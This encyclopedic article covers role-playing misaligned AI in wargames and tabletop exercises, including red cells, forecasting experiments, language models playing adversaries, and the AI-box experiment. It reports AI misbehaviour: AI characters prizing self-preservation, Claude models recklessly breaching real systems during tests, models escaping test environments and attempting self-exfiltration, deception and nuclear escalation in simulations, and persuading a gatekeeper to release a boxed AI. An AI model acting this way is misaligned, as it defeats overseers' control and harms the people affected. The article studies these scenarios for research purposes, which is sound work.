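# Role-playing a misaligned AI in wargames and tabletop exercises

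## What it means to play a misaligned AI

Some wargames and tabletop exercises about advanced artificial intelligence have one participant play the AI itself, often with goals that its makers did not intend. The AI researcher Steven Adler played this role in a crisis simulation based on *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems that help build their own successors become superhuman by the end of 2027. About a dozen people took part, including players for the US President and his Chief of Staff. Adler rolled dice to determine his character's values, and the result was that it would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity.

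These exercises borrow their form from the armed forces and emergency planners, who have long asked people to act out enemies and disasters. Many have participants play only the companies and governments around the AI, and leave the AI's behaviour to a script or to the person running the event.

### Wargames, tabletop exercises and umpires

A wargame is an exercise in which players make decisions for opposing sides and those decisions change what happens next. The modern form comes from Prussia in the 1820s, where two officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote rules for representing tactical manoeuvres and called the result a *Kriegsspiel*. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) defines a wargame as one where the players' decisions shape events and events shape their decisions in turn. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* adds that the players must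 be human. If an automated system makes all the decisions, the NATO command counts the event as computer-assisted analysis. That rule is sensible for training officers but fits less well with research on AI, where one open question is whether a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) can serve as a player.

A tabletop exercise is a discussion, usually a few hours long, in which players respond in role to an unfolding scenario. In FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the US doctrine for emergency exercises, a facilitator presents a list of problems and the group discusses them, understanding that nobody will be penalized for a bad answer. FEMA treats a "game" as a separate type of event, with rules and often rival teams.

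In practice, wargames and tabletop exercises overlap. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, treat the tabletop exercise as a medium-sized wargame, between the "decision game", which takes an hour or two, and the full-scale wargame, which can last more than a week and take a year to plan. They call their own exercise, Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, though it has turns, competing teams, budgets and a chart of technologies to unlock. Readers therefore can't tell from the label alone how much the players' decisions mattered.

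An umpire determines what the players' decisions achieve. Organisers also call the umpire the adjudicator, the facilitator or, when several people share the job, the white cell. An umpire can rely on expert judgement, a book of rules, a computer model or whatever the players agree is likely. Umpires often roll dice as well, because chance plays a part in war. If a commander orders a river crossing at night, for example, the umpire might judge that it would work two times in three, roll a die, and announce that it has failed. The UK Ministry of Defence advises umpires not to steer the game too much, because they can become the "dominant player". NATO Allied Command Transformation wants the rules to have some analytic basis, such as historical or engineering data. No historical data exist for an AI more capable than any person, so the umpire has little besides judgement to rely on.

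### Why planners give the enemy a player

The red cell is the player or team who thinks and acts as the adversary and wants that side to win. It differs from a red team, which the glossary *Wargame Related Acronyms and Terms* defines as a group of experts who look for weaknesses in plans and ideas. AI companies use "red-teaming" in a similar sense, for attempts to make a model misbehave.

In 1912, William McCarty Little of the US Navy gave the classic reason for having a live opponent in a wargame. He thought the power of wargames lay in "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room", eager to exploit every mistake. A planner who works alone tends to imagine enemy replies that the plan can handle, but an opposing player has no reason to choose only those.

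Playing the enemy can also reveal facts. The Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit, which worked from 1942 to 1945 on protecting convoys from German submarines, began by playing out how a submarine might best approach a convoy at night. The games suggested that the submarines were slipping in among the supply ships and using them as cover, rather than attacking from outside the convoy. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, this theory proved correct.

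According to NATO Allied Command Transformation, the director of a wargame often constrains the red cell, partly or completely, so that the event meets its objectives. A general who needs to practise a withdrawal, for example, will not learn much if the red cell does not advance. When a red cell does something striking, the player may have thought of it or the organisers may have required it.

A red cell that plays a human enemy can draw on many sources. Armed forces write down their doctrine and train to it, and their past campaigns show how closely they follow it. Defectors can describe which orders officers obey and which they quietly ignore. Specialists who have spent a career on one country's language, politics and forces can join the cell or correct it. Players also rely, almost without noticing, on the fact that the enemy is a human being who gets tired and frightened, cares what his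 comrades think of him and usually wants to live. When these sources don't cover a situation, a player can ask what he would do in the enemy's position, and the answer will often be roughly right.

Wrongly assuming that an adversary reasons and values things as you do is usually called mirror-imaging. A likely example comes from the US Naval War College, where officers played out a war with Japan many times before it happened. Admiral Chester Nimitz later told the college that nothing in the real war had come as a surprise, "absolutely nothing except the Kamikaze tactics" near its end. Nimitz did not say why the players had missed them, and Japan's desperate position by then may be part of the reason. But mirror-imaging could also explain it. American officers playing Japanese ones could work out ship movements and supply yet never consider a plan that required the pilot to die, because they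 would not have considered it for their own side.

### Misaligned AI, rogue AI and rogue labs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a misaligned AI system broadly, as one that tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users, particular communities or society as a whole. Even a clumsy failure can fit this definition. One of the report's examples is an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, threaten and hack him, which nobody had meant it to do.

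Exercises usually need a narrower definition, in which a misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such goals could arise because developers shape a modern AI system's aims through training rather than writing them in directly. They reward behaviour that looks right, which is not always the behaviour they want. A system rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests might learn to write good programs, or only to get past the tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this kind of loophole-finding as a leading concern among people who build AI evaluations.

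An AI can behave in misaligned ways without any apparent misaligned goal. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued the task recklessly and explained away evidence that the targets were real, but it found no sign of any goal beyond the task. A player cast as one of these models would have the easy job of trying to solve the exercise without asking too many questions. Adler's brief was different because it gave his character an interest of its own that conflicted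 with everyone else's.

An AI can have such an interest without being malicious, and Adler remarked that his character was not evil. The interest also does not have to lead to open conflict, because a misaligned AI might do what people ask for a long time if that serves its purposes. It becomes a rogue AI when it acts against the people responsible for it or outside their control.

The villain in an exercise can also be a rogue lab, an AI developer whose player portrays it as hiding risks, breaking agreements or putting its own gain above safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues repeatedly saw a mild version of this over 43 games of Intelligence Rising: people playing technology firms stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority inside the company. A rogue lab and a misaligned AI are independent roles, since a scrupulous lab may build a misaligned AI by accident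 and a dishonest one may own a system that follows its instructions. Playing them is also very different. A rogue lab is still a human part, driven by ambition, fear of a rival and the temptation to shade the truth, which are familiar to anyone who has worked in an organisation.

### A script, an umpire's ruling or a player

Organisers who want a misaligned AI in their exercise can represent it in three ways.

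Organisers can write the AI's actions into the scenario beforehand, so that nobody plays it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes exercises in which RAND, a US research organisation, did this. Participants acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and responded to a prepared crisis in two turns. In the second turn, they learned that AI agents with no known motive had caused the events of the first. A scripted AI gives every group much the same problem, which makes their responses easier to compare, but it cannot exploit mistakes that the scenario's writers did not foresee.

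An umpire, rather than a script, can decide how safe the AI is. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game played with cards and dice (Axios, *Seeing the future of AI*, 2025), the players run governments and companies that compete to develop advanced AI. If a team succeeds, the facilitator rules on how safe its system is. The players' earlier choices can therefore matter, but so do the facilitator's beliefs about AI, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators differed somewhat in how they made this ruling.

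The organisers can instead let a player make the AI's decisions. This player may be a person with a role card, as Adler was, or a language model given a written description of its situation and aims. Either can bargain, wait, mislead people or change its plan when they react, much as a red cell does.

Researchers call it self-exfiltration when an AI copies itself out of the company that built it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that controlled experiments have produced attempts at this under specific circumstances. Escaping a test environment is a lesser feat. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that several of its models had done so.

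In a scripted exercise, the players read in a briefing that the AI has escaped and copies of it are running in data centres abroad. They can argue about what to do next, but no precaution could have prevented the escape. If an umpire decides whether the AI escapes, the outcome depends on what has happened so far. For example, if the company's team cut its security budget two turns ago, the umpire might put the chance of an escape at one in three, roll, and tell the table the result. If a player controls the AI, that player has to decide whether to attempt an escape at all. The player might judge that the AI is better off staying where people trust it and give it computing power, or might spend three turns persuading a friendly executive to move it somewhere less secure. The umpire would still rule on whether the attempt worked.

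If the AI's escape is scripted, any evidence from the exercise is about the people who respond to it. If an umpire rules that the AI escapes, the ruling shows what one informed person finds plausible. If a player decides that the AI escapes, the decision shows what that player thought such an AI would do, given the role card and the state of the game.

Real exercises often mix these methods, because what the AI wants, what it tries and what it achieves can each be decided in a different way. In Adler's exercise, dice determined the AI's values and a person chose its actions. Another organiser could let the player choose the AI's goals but script how its powers grow. Readers told only that "someone played the AI" therefore can't know which of these that person decided.

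### Unfamiliar goals and superior ability

A person who plays a superhuman misaligned AI has to portray a mind that wants different things and is also far more capable. Either difficulty can occur without the other. A chess program plays better than any human, but its goal is easy to understand, whereas most people can outwit a wasp, but hardly anyone could say what it is like to want what a wasp wants.

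A role card can state an AI's goal in a sentence, but the player then has to work out what follows from holding it. Adler's character was to put its own preservation first. People also want to survive, but an AI can exist in many copies, so the player has to decide whether the character would count itself as preserved if the company deleted it while an identical copy ran elsewhere, or if it remained only as a stored file that nobody ever started again. A human player has no experience of such choices, and the answers could change how the character bargains.

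A player who knows precisely what a superintelligent AI wants may still be unable to plan as well as it would. Adler observed that his plans were probably all worse than those a real superintelligence could devise. An umpire can make up some of the difference by ruling that the AI finds a way past a defence, even if nobody in the room can say how, but the umpire is then playing part of the AI's role.

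If the AI loses, its player may have pursued the wrong aims skillfully, or pursued the right aims with only the ideas a human would think of, and the score does not show which. Both problems are smaller when the player portrays a human adversary, and the portrayal can then be checked against the real adversary's conduct.

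## How accurately people and language models play a human adversary

The forecasting researcher Kesten Green spent much of the 2000s testing how accurately people play the parties to real conflicts, by comparing their decisions in role with those the real parties had made. He did some of this work with J. Scott Armstrong of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School.

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, begins with a New Zealand electricity company, Contact Energy, which wanted to know how its competitors would behave after the government broke up the state generator. Its executives role-played the managers of the generating companies in simulated trading sessions. They behaved so differently from how they expected real managers to behave that they ignored the results. One of them later told Green that the exercise had predicted the market correctly and that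 the company had suffered for ignoring it.

### Acting out real conflicts

Green and Armstrong used real disputes between a few decision-makers with a lot at stake, and avoided ones that participants were likely to recognise. One was a strike by nurses whose managers had already given much larger pay rises to junior doctors and intensive-care nurses. In another, from 1975, Iraq and Syria massed troops on their border because a new Syrian dam was holding back the Euphrates. Participants received a description of the dispute and a short list of decisions the parties might have made. A forecast was correct if it matched the decision the parties actually made. Choosing at random from the lists would have given the right answer about 28% of the time.

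Some participants used unaided judgement, which meant reading the description and choosing the most likely decision. Others used what Green and Armstrong call role thinking, which means imagining yourself in another person's position. They read about all the parties, then considered what each would prefer and how likely it was to happen. Other participants acted out the dispute, a method Green and Armstrong later called simulated interaction. Each person took one role and bargained face to face with people in the other roles. Each group's decision became its forecast.

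In the nurses' dispute, for example, each group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. Green assigned the roles before the players read about the dispute, so they read about it from the viewpoint of a manager or a union negotiator. They wore name badges, introduced themselves in character and could improvise as long as they stayed in role and kept to the description. The two sides could talk privately and chose when to meet. If they had not settled after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator, because a new employment law had put the real parties in a similar position. Of the 22 groups, 18 ended with the decision the real parties had made. Two groups were still arguing when Green stopped them after an hour and a half, and for these he counted the decision the players thought would have followed.

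Across six conflicts, role-players matched the real decision in 64% of 158 forecasts. People using unaided judgement were right in 28% of 207 forecasts, almost exactly the rate expected by chance. Green also consulted 21 specialists in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, and they were right 37% of the time. Commentators suggested that other types of conflict might suit game theorists better. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three disputes of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict, and dropped one of the original six because the opposing side never appeared in it. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the resulting eight conflicts.

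| Conflict | Chance | Novices, unaided | Game theorists | Novices interacting in role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telephone company resists a takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel executives consider buying new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
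| An employee contests her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-players did best in every row, though nearly all of them were university students with no special knowledge of the disputes. An organisation that ran several groups and took the most common result would have done even better, because that result was correct for seven of the eight conflicts. The exception was the artists' protest, in which the government gave way completely and most groups expected a similar but less generous outcome. Few people expect role-players to do best. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, conflict managers and others to guess how the methods would compare, and the median guess was 40% for role-players and 50% for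 game theorists.

Role thinking did about as badly as unaided judgement. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) found that 33% of 107 forecasts by organisational behaviour students were correct, as were 31% of 101 forecasts by naval postgraduates, whom they treated as experts. Random guessing would again have been right 28% of the time. When groups of novices acted out the same nine conflicts, they were right 60% of the time.

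This is a problem for anyone who plans by asking "what would I do if I were them?". Other psychologists have found something similar outside conflicts. According to ACCA's *A matter of perspective*, an article for accountants, Epley and colleagues ran 25 experiments in which people predicted what others thought, felt or preferred. Imagining the other person's perspective never improved the predictions and seemed to make them worse. If people start with a mistaken idea of someone, thinking harder about that person's perspective can make the mistake worse.

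### Why interacting worked better than imagining

Green and Armstrong's explanation is that a conflict is too complicated for one person to simulate in their head. To predict the nurses' settlement, a reader has to guess management's opening offer, then the union's reply, then how management will take that reply. An error at any step can make the later guesses wrong. Suppose someone guesses each move correctly four times in five. The chance of guessing five moves in a row correctly is 0.8^5, or about one in three, so a person who understands each side fairly well can still get the outcome wrong. Players in a room avoid much of this guesswork because the one playing the union negotiator hears the actual offer, is annoyed or relieved by it, and answers.

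Extra information does not seem to explain the gap. Green cites an experiment by Armstrong and Hutcherson in which judges who received the role descriptions forecast no better than those who did not.

In the conflict that Green later dropped, the directors of a drug company were in dispute with consumers of one of its products, and no one played the consumers. Game theorists were right 84% of the time and role-players 76%. This was the only conflict in which game theorists did better than role-players, as one would expect if the advantage of role-playing comes from meeting an opponent. But unaided judges were right only 34% of the time, so role-playing helped a great deal even without an opponent. Sitting on a board with other people who are also trying to act like directors may be enough to change what a person is willing to decide.

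The forecasting researcher George Wright suggested another explanation, which a student summarises in *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016). Most people have been through conflicts, but someone who reads about a steel company's investments is unlikely to see the connection. Wright suspected that people draw on this experience only once they are caught up in a role-play. His account is compatible with Green and Armstrong's, and it would help explain why students could do so well in the roles of executives and generals.

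Armstrong's *Role Playing* (2001) advises casting players who are somewhat similar to the people they represent. Green tested this with the steel company. In eight groups, he gave the chairman's part to students who thought of themselves as natural leaders, and the financial and planning parts to those who were good with numbers. Five of the eight groups reached the real decision, compared with five of the nine groups cast at random. Roughly matching temperament made no visible difference, but the test was far too small to detect a modest effect. All the players were also already similar to the real executives in the way that matters to Wright, because they had argued with colleagues, wanted things they could not have and worried about looking foolish.

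### Doubts about the experiments

Role thinking and interaction are hard to compare directly because individuals made the role-thinking forecasts and groups made the others. A student reviewer points this out in *Role Thinking* (2014), a blog post that shares the paper's title. A group that discussed everyone's point of view without acting out the roles might have closed some of the gap in accuracy. Green and Armstrong assumed that it would not, because individuals had done hardly better than chance. The reviewer suggests testing such groups, which would settle the question.

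Eight or nine conflicts are also a small sample, and Green accepts that he can't show they are representative. Some of the original reviewers complained that there were too few participants. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, replied that surveys of expert opinion need only five to 20 people, because each expert draws on knowledge of many other people's behaviour. That is a fair defence of the game theorists' sample, but it doesn't apply to the role-players, whose own behaviour was the data. There were 10 to 22 groups for each of the eight conflicts, which is enough to make the overall pattern convincing, but the individual percentages are rough.

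The list of options is a more serious limitation for wargaming. Participants chose from a handful of options that always included the real decision, and in most cases someone had compiled the list after the conflict was over. The red cell in an open-ended wargame has no such list. The American officers who did not foresee kamikaze attacks would probably have left them off a list of options, and even an excellent player could not then have chosen them. The person who writes the options can therefore introduce mirror-imaging before anyone starts to play.

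Armstrong assessed the work favourably, but he was hardly a neutral judge. He had collected most of the earlier data and had publicly supported role-playing. He also expected reviewers to reject the 2002 paper, so, by his own account, he got the editor's permission to promise Green that the journal would accept it if Green answered any substantive concerns reasonably. Armstrong argues that the study favoured the game theorists in several ways, because they had volunteered, knew that Green would publish their names, and could take as long as they liked, whereas some of the students were sitting in a class. He also wanted someone who believed in game theory to repeat the experiments. Green replied to his commentators in *Embroiled in a conflict* (Green, 2002) and maintained that their concerns did not threaten his conclusion.

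Even if the numbers are right, they measure whether a whole group reached the real decision, which is narrower than how accurately the players portrayed each side. The students who played Iraq and Syria reached the real outcome, in which Syria released more water, in nine games out of ten, but they may have used arguments that no Iraqi or Syrian minister would have used. Two errors can also cancel out, if a union negotiator gives way too easily to a manager who is too stubborn. The result may still be good enough for a planner who wants to know how the dispute will end, but it shows less about how the Iraqi government thinks than the 90% suggests.

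*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) nevertheless cites this work as evidence that role-play forecasts better than unaided judgement in certain situations. That inference is reasonable for players who represent presidents and chief executives, although the paper's scenarios run years into the future and Green's players bargained over a single decision. All the parties in the conflicts tested were human, so the work offers no direct evidence about players who represent an AI.

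### How a language model becomes a player

Groups of people who can act out a crisis are slow and expensive to assemble, and Russia specialists are harder to find than students. Several organisations have therefore tried using language models to play the adversary. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a simple design from the research arm of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that the CIA set up to find useful technology. The organiser writes a scenario in ordinary prose and a short description of each player. For each player, a model reads the description and the history of the game so far, then writes what that player does next. Another instance of the model acts as umpire, reading all the moves and writing an account of what happened, which is added to the history for the next turn. People can take over any of these roles,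 including the umpire's.

Whatever makes a Snow Globe player act Russian or American, cautious or reckless, must therefore come from its written description or the model's training. The same is true of more elaborate designs. A wargame at George Mason University shows how hard it can be to tell afterwards which of the two a player's behavior came from.

### ChatGPT as Russia in the Arctic

In November 2025 the university's National Security Institute had ChatGPT play Russia against fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports on the game, which was meant to test the model rather than the officers. The game opened with a Russian drilling platform anchoring near Svalbard, inside Norway's exclusive economic zone, with an escort from the Northern Fleet. The NATO players had to decide whether the platform was civilian infrastructure,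 a commercial venture or a military encroachment.

The institute used an off-the-shelf model, ChatGPT 4.0, which was already far behind the leading models, and focused its effort on the prompt. The prompt told ChatGPT to weigh Russia's strategic priorities, the influence of its institutions and the risk of escalation before announcing one national decision. Each institution had a numerical weight, with the largest for Putin's regime and smaller ones for the foreign ministry, the defence ministry and two of the intelligence services. Events could shift these weights slightly. For instance, the defence ministry gained 0.1 if NATO used force, and the foreign ministry gained the same if diplomatic protests grew.

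The scoring also included an escalation penalty, which averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability within Russia. A dramatic military move would tend to raise all three, so it needed a large expected benefit to score better than a quieter option. With each decision, ChatGPT had to give a rationale of two or three sentences and one line on where each institution stood.

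Both sides started with the same incomplete information and made their opening moves at the same time. They then responded to each other over several turns, while a gamemaster introduced new developments and intelligence. The NATO players had 30 minutes each turn to agree on a response by majority. If they failed, the alliance did nothing that turn, although individual countries could still act. The gamemaster checked ChatGPT's moves for obvious errors and impossibilities but did not rewrite them.

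ChatGPT preferred moves it could deny or present as harmless. It declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform on an invented legal basis and sent unmanned underwater vehicles to map weak points in seabed cables. When Norway tried to board and inspect the platform, ChatGPT blocked the way with armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage portraying the boarding as aggression. It then ran more underwater operations to discourage another attempt.

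Afterwards, the attachés and four Russia specialists who had not taken part gave their views, and many of them recognised this pattern. Russia has often combined legal claims, economic pressure, propaganda and deniable operations while staying below the level that would unite its opponents, and ChatGPT kept up this combination from turn to turn. Its moves also caused difficulty for the NATO players. The response to the boarding split them, with some wanting to press on and others afraid of losing the public argument. ChatGPT was therefore a useful opponent to practise against, but that does not make it an accurate one, since a red cell can divide an alliance with a plan that Moscow would never adopt.

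The specialists expected more volatility from Russia than ChatGPT showed. ChatGPT never made a direct nuclear threat, staged a provocation for its own sake or reacted out of proportion. One specialist called it logical and measured. Another said that Russia tends to treat escalation as a repeated game of chicken, in which each side waits for the other to swerve, and found little of this in the play. The simulated Putin did not telephone anyone, although leaders have contacted each other directly in past crises. ChatGPT also did not show the suspicion that leads Russian officials to read hostility into well-meant Western actions, or the fear of humiliation that can outweigh material losses.

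ChatGPT's Russia also functioned far better than the real one. Every turn, it produced a neat package of military, diplomatic and economic measures, with no sign of the corruption, supply problems and bad information passed up the chain of command that hamper real Russian operations. Some measures seemed to be included only to complete the package. At one point ChatGPT proposed an Arctic environmental conference under the UN, which served no identifiable Russian aim.

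ChatGPT also got facts wrong. It based its safety zone on the 1974 SOLAS convention, a treaty on safety at sea, but the Latvian attaché pointed out during play that the treaty doesn't provide for such zones. It also offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. A real government might cite a treaty in bad faith, and a player could do so deliberately, but that would not explain the gas offer.

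### What came from the prompt and what came from the model

Wolfe attributes the lack of volatility to two likely causes. The escalation penalty rewarded caution, and language models learn from written argument that may incline them towards reasoned, consensus-style answers. The penalty is the more obvious explanation. A player who loses points for alarming NATO, China and the Russian public will avoid nuclear threats whatever its own inclinations, and a human red cell under the same scoring would probably have been more cautious too. The institute reports only one game and no run without the penalty, so it is unclear how much of the caution would have remained without it.

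The prompt more clearly caused other weaknesses, either by asking for them or by leaving something out. It required a single coordinated decision each turn, which ChatGPT provided. It gave ChatGPT no overall objective, which may be why the environmental conference seemed to lead nowhere. It gave Putin's regime the largest weight but contained nothing about how Putin makes decisions or what provokes him. It also left out the GRU, the military intelligence agency responsible for much of Russia's more aggressive covert activity. Some players felt that the pressure rose at a steady rate whatever NATO did, and Wolfe notes that adjustments of 0.1 were too small to produce a real change in behaviour. The missing friction was also partly due to the umpiring, since the gamemaster could have ruled that a ship had broken down or an order had arrived late.

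The factual errors are the most likely to reflect a fault in the model itself, since a penalty on escalation would not lead a player to invent gas exports to Poland. Language models of that generation often produced plausible but false details, and Wolfe suggests using a person or a further prompt to check the facts before the other players see them. Newer models may well make fewer such mistakes.

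Wolfe acknowledges that the accuracy of ChatGPT's behaviour is inherently difficult to validate. Green could compare his students' decisions with what had really happened, but Russia has never anchored this platform, so the institute had to ask people whether ChatGPT's behaviour seemed plausible. Green's results are a reason to treat those answers with caution, because a specialist who reads a transcript and judges whether Russia would act that way is using judgement without interaction, which did little better than chance in his experiments. Russia specialists know much more about their subject than his judges did about steel or nursing, and their comments on treaties and institutions are easy to verify, but their sense of how volatile Moscow would have been in this crisis deserves less weight. A team of Russia experts playing the same scenario would have provided a better comparison, but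 the institute did not have one.

### Personalities on request

Wolfe's main remedy is to write a profile of the leader into the prompt, covering his tolerance for risk, what provokes him and the point at which he overreacts. An earlier experiment gives some reason to doubt this would have worked with ChatGPT 4.0. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put 214 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had OpenAI models of the time simulate teams of such experts in the same crisis. People and models broadly agreed on what to do, but they differed on many individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. When the models wrote out the players' discussion before deciding, the simulated experts hardly disagreed with one another.

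The researchers then told the models that the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, and found no significant difference in what the teams decided. A human player given either role card would surely have acted on it. If a description that crude made no detectable difference, a careful paragraph on Putin's sensitivity to humiliation might have changed the wording of ChatGPT's speeches but not its decisions. The result applies to the models tested, all of which are now old. It may also make the human baseline look better than it is, because the experts were playing a game and nobody knows what a real administration would have done.

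Newer models have behaved very differently from the cautious Russia of the Arctic game. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). The models announced intentions they did not mean to carry out and reasoned at length about what their opponents believed. At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games. None chose to give in or withdraw, even when losing badly, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence.

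Payne's results suggest that language models can play a dangerous state, but not that they play one accurately, because real nuclear powers have gone through many crises since 1945 without using nuclear weapons. Reviewers who found ChatGPT's Russia too calm could fairly find Payne's leaders too violent. The two games used different models and different rules, so comparing them cannot show which caused the difference. But Payne also tested the same models under different rules. GPT-5.2 was restrained, almost passive, in games with no fixed end, and escalated sharply when given a deadline.

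## Two games in which people play the AI: the AI-box experiment and The Treacherous Turn

Critics of ChatGPT's portrayal of Russia could compare it with what Moscow had done in earlier crises, but there was no such record for the character that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, played in March 2002. He played an AI more intelligent than any human, confined to one computer and able to communicate only by typing. Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper, who only had to keep refusing to let the AI out, but Russell let it out.

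Yudkowsky devised the AI-box experiment to settle an argument. People kept suggesting to him that developers could keep a powerful AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they were sure it was safe. He would reply that the AI would persuade the programmers to release it. The usual answer was that nothing it typed could do that, because a person can always say no.

That answer is a prediction about the speaker's own behaviour, so a game can test it. The gatekeeper resolves beforehand, as firmly as he likes, not to release the AI, and Yudkowsky tries to change his mind. If a human can persuade him, he has less reason to be confident that he could resist a superintelligence.

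### The rules of the AI-box experiment

The players in the first games agreed only that the conversation would last at least two hours and that its contents would stay secret. After his second game, in July 2002, Yudkowsky wrote a longer protocol for anyone who wanted to try the experiment. He reported that he had followed its rules for the AI player in both games.

The AI player may promise the gatekeeper's character anything but may not bribe or threaten the real person. The only real money is what Yudkowsky calls a handicap, which the AI player pays if the AI stays confined. It was $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. The AI does not win by tricking him into typing the words or by getting him to accept a blueprint or a limited internet connection, even one that a real AI could obviously use to escape.

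Within those limits, the AI player may lie and also decides many of the facts of the fictional world. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say the AI has produced one, and both players then treat the cure as real. If the gatekeeper inspects the AI's source code, the AI player says what the gatekeeper finds. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the game skips ahead a week. The AI player therefore doesn't need a superintelligence's scientific ability, but does have to persuade the gatekeeper without help from the rules.

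The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up and can't arrange to destroy the AI as soon as it asks for its freedom. He alone has the authority to release it, so he can't refer the decision to a committee, and he may not consult his friends. Otherwise he can resist however he likes, even if he is illogical, refuses flatly or drops out of character. He also has the final say in any dispute about the protocol.

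Some of these rules make the AI player's task harder than a real AI's would be. A real AI might have months to persuade its guards, or might escape through a software flaw without persuading anyone. But the rules also remove some ordinary protections. In a comment on *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, one reader said he would naturally respond to a plausible request from a real AI by sleeping on it and asking some other smart people. Yudkowsky proposed variants in which several gatekeepers must all agree, but said he had no time to run them himself.

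The protocol specifies almost nothing about what the AI wants. The AI player can invent any history and purpose for the character, but the only aim it must have is to get out, which is a familiar human goal. The game therefore tests whether a human can reproduce a little of a superintelligence's ability, but largely doesn't test whether a human can portray unfamiliar goals.

### Wins and losses

Yudkowsky won both games in 2002. The second gatekeeper, David McFadzean, knew that Russell had released the AI but was still sure that he himself would not. Yudkowsky later played three more games, against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first and lost the other two. He then stopped, because he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

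Other people have since played the AI, with less success. A player who uses the name Tuxedage played the best-known series of games. He lost one in January 2013. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* then reported two victories, one as the AI and one as the gatekeeper. He lost two more games that September. Tuxedage wrote that he knew of a great many games but of no winning AI players except Yudkowsky and himself, though he later added a link to one other victory. He called a win for the AI the exception rather than the norm.

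People have continued to play the game since. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a gatekeeper describes releasing the AI. In *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to an anonymous gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting and did not want to summarize it. One reader thought that a determined gatekeeper could win by being bored for two hours.

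Nobody can calculate a success rate from these reports, because there is no register of games and players choose which ones to write up. A game in which the gatekeeper lets the AI out makes a much better story than one in which he keeps refusing, so AI wins may be overreported, although several AI players have published their defeats.

The players also changed the rules. Tuxedage banned gatekeepers from answering every message with a single letter or browsing other websites, because he thought both were against the spirit of the experiment. The bans presumably helped the AI. He also later charged $300 for a game and another $450 if he won, whereas in Yudkowsky's original version the AI player paid the gatekeeper for not letting the AI out.

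### What five games and no transcripts can support

Russell and McFadzean could not imagine what would persuade them, but they gave in, so their failure to imagine it was a poor guide to what they would do. The small number of games does not weaken that conclusion, because one honest win is enough to refute someone who says there is no chance he will give in.

Yudkowsky's five games are too few to estimate precisely how often gatekeepers would release the AI. Even if his gatekeepers had been a random sample of some population, three releases in five games would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The games are also only weak evidence that larger sums of money caused his two losses. He won both games played for $10 or $20 and only one of the three played for thousands, but if the stakes had made no difference and his three wins had fallen among the five games by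 chance, he would still have won both low-stakes games three times in ten.

The money also makes a refusal harder to interpret. A gatekeeper who decides that his character ought to release the AI loses little by saying so when $10 is at stake, but if he stands to lose $5,000, he has a strong reason to refuse whatever he thinks about the story. Games with small stakes could therefore be a better test of persuasion, but they leave out how much someone guarding a real superintelligence would have to lose.

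The gatekeepers were also unlike typical guards. Yudkowsky said he would play only people who advocated confining a superhuman AI and could not imagine how it might persuade them. This was a sensible way to choose opponents for an argument, but it selected people who were unusually confident and already interested in the subject. One reader of Tuxedage's report wondered whether members of that community lose because they take arguments too seriously, a weakness most people lack. The later gatekeepers who offered large sums seem to have been mainly curious. None of the gatekeepers guarded an AI as a job, with training, colleagues and a manager.

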